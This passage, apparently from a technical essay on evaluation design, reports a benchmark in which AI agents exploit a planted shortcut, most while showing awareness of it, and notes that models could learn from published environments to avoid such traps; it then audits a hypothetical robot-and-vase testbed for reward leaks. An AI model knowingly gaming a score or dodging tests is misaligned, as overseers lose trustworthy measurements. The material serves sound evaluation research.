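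A less conspicuous planted shortcut would help, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts one in the data. In one task, agents predict a number for each record, and many records come from the same source, such as one device. The public test uses the same sources as the training data, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of finding the general pattern. A private test uses new sources, where this shortcut fails. A large gap between the two scores therefore reveals that an agent used the shortcut.

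Across three such tasks and seven agents, judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking showed awareness of the problem, so recognising a shortcut doesn't stop a model from using it. A model can recognise a shortcut, however, without realising that somebody planted it as a test. It is also debatable whether the runs without the rule count as hacking, because the agents were told to maximise the public score, and looking up past values is sensible if the same devices will appear again.

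Planted shortcuts may lose their value once they are public. Roth and colleagues released all 89 terminal environments and 2,225 records of agents' runs. Other researchers can check and reuse them, but future models may also learn from them to avoid "admin" folders. Testers who rely on this method should keep some planted shortcuts private.

### A full audit of the vase and the lamp

The testbed with the robot, the vase and the lamp is small enough to audit by hand. In it, the 4-step route breaks the vase and the 8-step route leaves it intact. Suppose the testbed is meant to show that a robot can learn from a few labelled episodes that breaking vases is bad, and apply this in new rooms. The testbed is imaginary, so the figures below are calculated from its rules.

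The auditor first lists everything the robot receives: the camera image, R, the number of steps, the end of the episode, and any files or logs. The image shows both the vase and the lamp. R is 10 minus the number of steps, so it carries the same information as the step count.

The auditor next checks trivial policies. In the original room, a robot that always takes the longer route gets an R* of 2, the best possible score, without using any information about the vase. The test is therefore invalid even without the lamp. To fix this, the auditor adds rooms where the vase stands on the long route. In those rooms, the short route scores 6 and the long route scores 2 − 10 = −8.

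| Policy | R*, vase on the short route | R*, vase on the long route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Always long | 2 | −8 | −3 |
| Random route | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Avoid the vase | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Always taking the short route, the best trivial policy, still earns an average R* of 1 out of 4. The auditor can instead report (average R* − 1) / 3, which scores that policy 0 and a robot that avoids the vase 1.

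The auditor then tests how well each channel predicts whether R* is lower than R. The records contain equal numbers of episodes on each route in each kind of room, so the vase breaks in half of the episodes.

| Channel | Usable information, original room | Usable information, both kinds of room |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Step count, or R | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Position of the vase | 0 bits | 0 bits |
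| Position of the vase and step count | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the original room, the step count leaked as much information as the lamp. The new rooms remove the step-count leak but not the lamp leak. A robot that understands the task should combine where the vase was with which way it went, so the last row doesn't show a leak.

The auditor tests whether trained robots rely on the lamp by keeping it dark while the vase breaks. As a placebo, the auditor dims an unrelated ceiling light by the same amount. Suppose three robots have attributed 0, 5 and 10 points of the penalty to the vase and the rest to the lamp. All three value the long route in the original room at 2.

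| Points attributed to the vase | Value of short route, normal | Value with placebo | Value with lamp dark | Route chosen with lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 6 | Short |
| 5 | −4 | −4 | 1 | Long |
| 10 | −4 | −4 | −4 | Long |

The auditor has to record these values as well as the choices, because the robot that splits the penalty equally still takes the right route.

The auditor now deletes the lamp from the scoring code and retrains the robots from scratch. As with the masked Atari scores, the auditor also trains a robot directly on R*, with and without the lamp, to check whether removing the lamp made the task itself harder.

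Deleting the lamp may not be enough if all the labelled episodes still come from the original room, because a robot can fit them by subtracting 10 points from any 4-step episode. It then takes the long route everywhere and averages −3, which is worse than choosing at random. The labelled episodes have to include both kinds of room, so that the step count no longer predicts the penalty.

The final test uses layouts that did not appear in the labelling or the repairs. A 10-step detour reveals the error of a robot that attributes only 5 points to the vase, because the robot takes the short route and scores −4 instead of 0. Some rooms should have a 16-step detour, which scores −6. Breaking the vase scores higher under R* in those rooms, so a robot that always avoids vases loses 2 points.

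The auditor's report should list the repairs, the scores of the trivial policies, and the results on the new layouts. It should also list what nobody has checked, such as whether the robot has learned anything about other fragile objects, or whether some untested combination of channels still predicts R*. The auditor can publish the method but should keep the new layouts private, because layouts that developers have trained on no longer test whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar room.
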